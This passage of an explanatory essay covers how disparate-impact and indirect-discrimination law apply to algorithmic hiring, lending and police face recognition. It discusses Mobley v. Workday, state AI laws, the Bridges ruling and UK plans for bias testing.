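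Disparate impact in employment is written into Title VII, which a president cannot repeal. National Law Review explains that the June opinion states the executive branch's legal position and does not change the statute. Workers can still sue employers themselves. HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) adds that state and local liability also remains, though the opinion may influence how both sides argue future cases. But workers have lost the help of an agency that could investigate an employer's software at public expense.

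### *Mobley v. Workday* and the states

The best-known private lawsuit is against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He alleged that employers using the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in one case less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed Derek Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates, but they show why disparate-impact doctrine matters for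 AI, since the case would have ended in 2024 without it.

Some states and cities have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating by race, or from using postcodes as a proxy for race. New York City requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools that compares selection rates by race and sex. Employers must publish the resulting ratios, but the city sets no minimum ratio. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict laws against discrimination in lending, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, which predicts lawsuits over the federal change.

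Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, imposed duties about both data and results. Developers had to tell their customers how they had checked the training data for bias. Both developers and users of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact. A company that followed the required procedures would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, so good practice with data could partly excuse a bad result. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while arguments about narrowing it continued. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he singled out Colorado's law and claimed that it might force models to produce false results.

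### Should unintended discrimination be illegal?

The Justice Department says its new rule means organisations "will be judged on their actual conduct, not on statistical outcomes" (quoted in Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) adds that the change follows the original meaning of the statute, avoids constitutional problems and lowers the cost of compliance.

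The constitutional concern is that an employer who fears a lawsuit over its statistics may try to improve those statistics by choosing people by race, which is itself discrimination. This risk is real if regulators treat a ratio such as four-fifths as a target, since an employer could reach it by setting a separate threshold for each racial group.

However, disparate-impact law does not require equal rates, because an employer with a good reason for a practice can keep it. The law can also encourage changes that do not use race. Changing the hospital algorithm's label from cost to chronic conditions is the sort of alternative a plaintiff can propose at the third step of a claim.

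Supporters of liability without intent can also point out that intent is a poor test for software. A model has no motives, and its developers may not know that it disadvantages anyone. Even if they learn of the harm and continue, US courts do not treat that knowledge as proof of intent. A worker would have to show that the employer chose the system at least partly because it would cause that harm.

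The June 2026 opinion would still allow statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review. Such evidence might help in a case like that of St George's medical school, whose program deliberately gave ethnic-minority applicants worse scores. It would do little in the case of the hospital algorithm, because the wish to predict costs is an obvious explanation unrelated to race.

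Liability gives organisations a reason to find and repair a disparity before someone sues, but it can also discourage them from looking, because a company that measures its error rates by race may create evidence that can be used against it. A rule that covers only intentional discrimination removes that risk, but it also removes much of the reason to measure. The case for liability is strongest where an organisation chose the label or threshold that caused the disparity and could easily have chosen a different one. It is weaker where the disparity reflects a real difference that the organisation did not cause and cannot reduce without doing its job worse.

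### *Bridges* and the duty to check

UK law bans indirect discrimination in much the same terms as EU law. It also imposes a public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to think about discrimination in advance and have "due regard" to the need to eliminate it. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, used this duty to challenge South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force scanned about 500,000 faces in roughly 50 deployments, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020).

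A lower court had rejected Bridges's claim, partly because nothing suggested that the software was biased. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that this "put the cart before the horse", because the police force had to make reasonable enquiries into whether the software was biased. The force had never checked it for racial or sex bias, either itself or through an independent test.

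The force relied on figures from one of its officers, who had found no sign of bias. Of 208 false alerts, 98.5% concerned people he classed as "white north European". The court replied that he did not know the ethnic mix of everyone who had walked past, because the system deleted the faces of people who did not trigger an alert.

Suppose 100,000 people passed the cameras. About 205 of the false alerts would be for white people and 3 for others.

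| White people in the crowd | False alert rate, white people | False alert rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| 99,500 | 0.21% | 0.60% |

The same alerts could therefore come from software that was worse for white people or from software that was much worse for everyone else.

Anil Jain, a computer scientist, told the court that an unbalanced training dataset can raise error rates for some groups, and that the force could not rule this out without knowing what the dataset contained. A witness from the supplier said that the data covered a wide range of ethnicities and had roughly equal numbers of men and women, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The judges accepted that this secrecy might be understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty. Requiring two people, including at least one police officer, to agree before anyone acted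 on a match did not satisfy the duty either, because people also make identification errors and the duty concerned the process the force had to follow.

Bridges won on this ground without proving that the data were faulty or that the software discriminated. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) point out in *Proving algorithmic discrimination* that the case raised the question of whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm and prove that it discriminates. The court put the burden of checking on the police, who could commission a test far more easily than a passer-by in Cardiff could. It did not require the police to see the training data, since an independent test could have been enough.

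However, the duty is limited. The court granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. A public body that investigates, finds a disparity and gives it proper thought may satisfy the duty and still keep the system. When police chiefs went back to a lower threshold for searches of the Police National Database, they already knew it produced more false matches for Black and Asian people. A challenge to that decision might therefore have to rely on the ban on indirect discrimination. The police would then need to show that the lower threshold was a proportionate way of catching offenders, which would be difficult without knowing how many extra correct matches it produced.

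### The UK's plans for police face recognition

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that police technology would have to pass rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. If a force breaks the rules, a new watchdog will be able to seek an injunction to stop it from using a technology. The government will also write a legal code of practice for the police and another for private businesses, including shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the plans to other public bodies.

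Under these plans, a force would need evidence about results before using a system, whereas *Bridges* requires it only to make reasonable enquiries. But the announcement does not specify how large a difference between racial groups would count as bias. The Home Office describes the replacement algorithm for database searches, which forces can start using in 2027, as "without bias". The National Physical Laboratory's tests support that description only at suitable thresholds, so a rule that covers the software but not its settings could miss a disparity.

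The plans are not yet law. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed them in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He expects the Police Reform Bill to provide the details, but the government had not yet put it before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.
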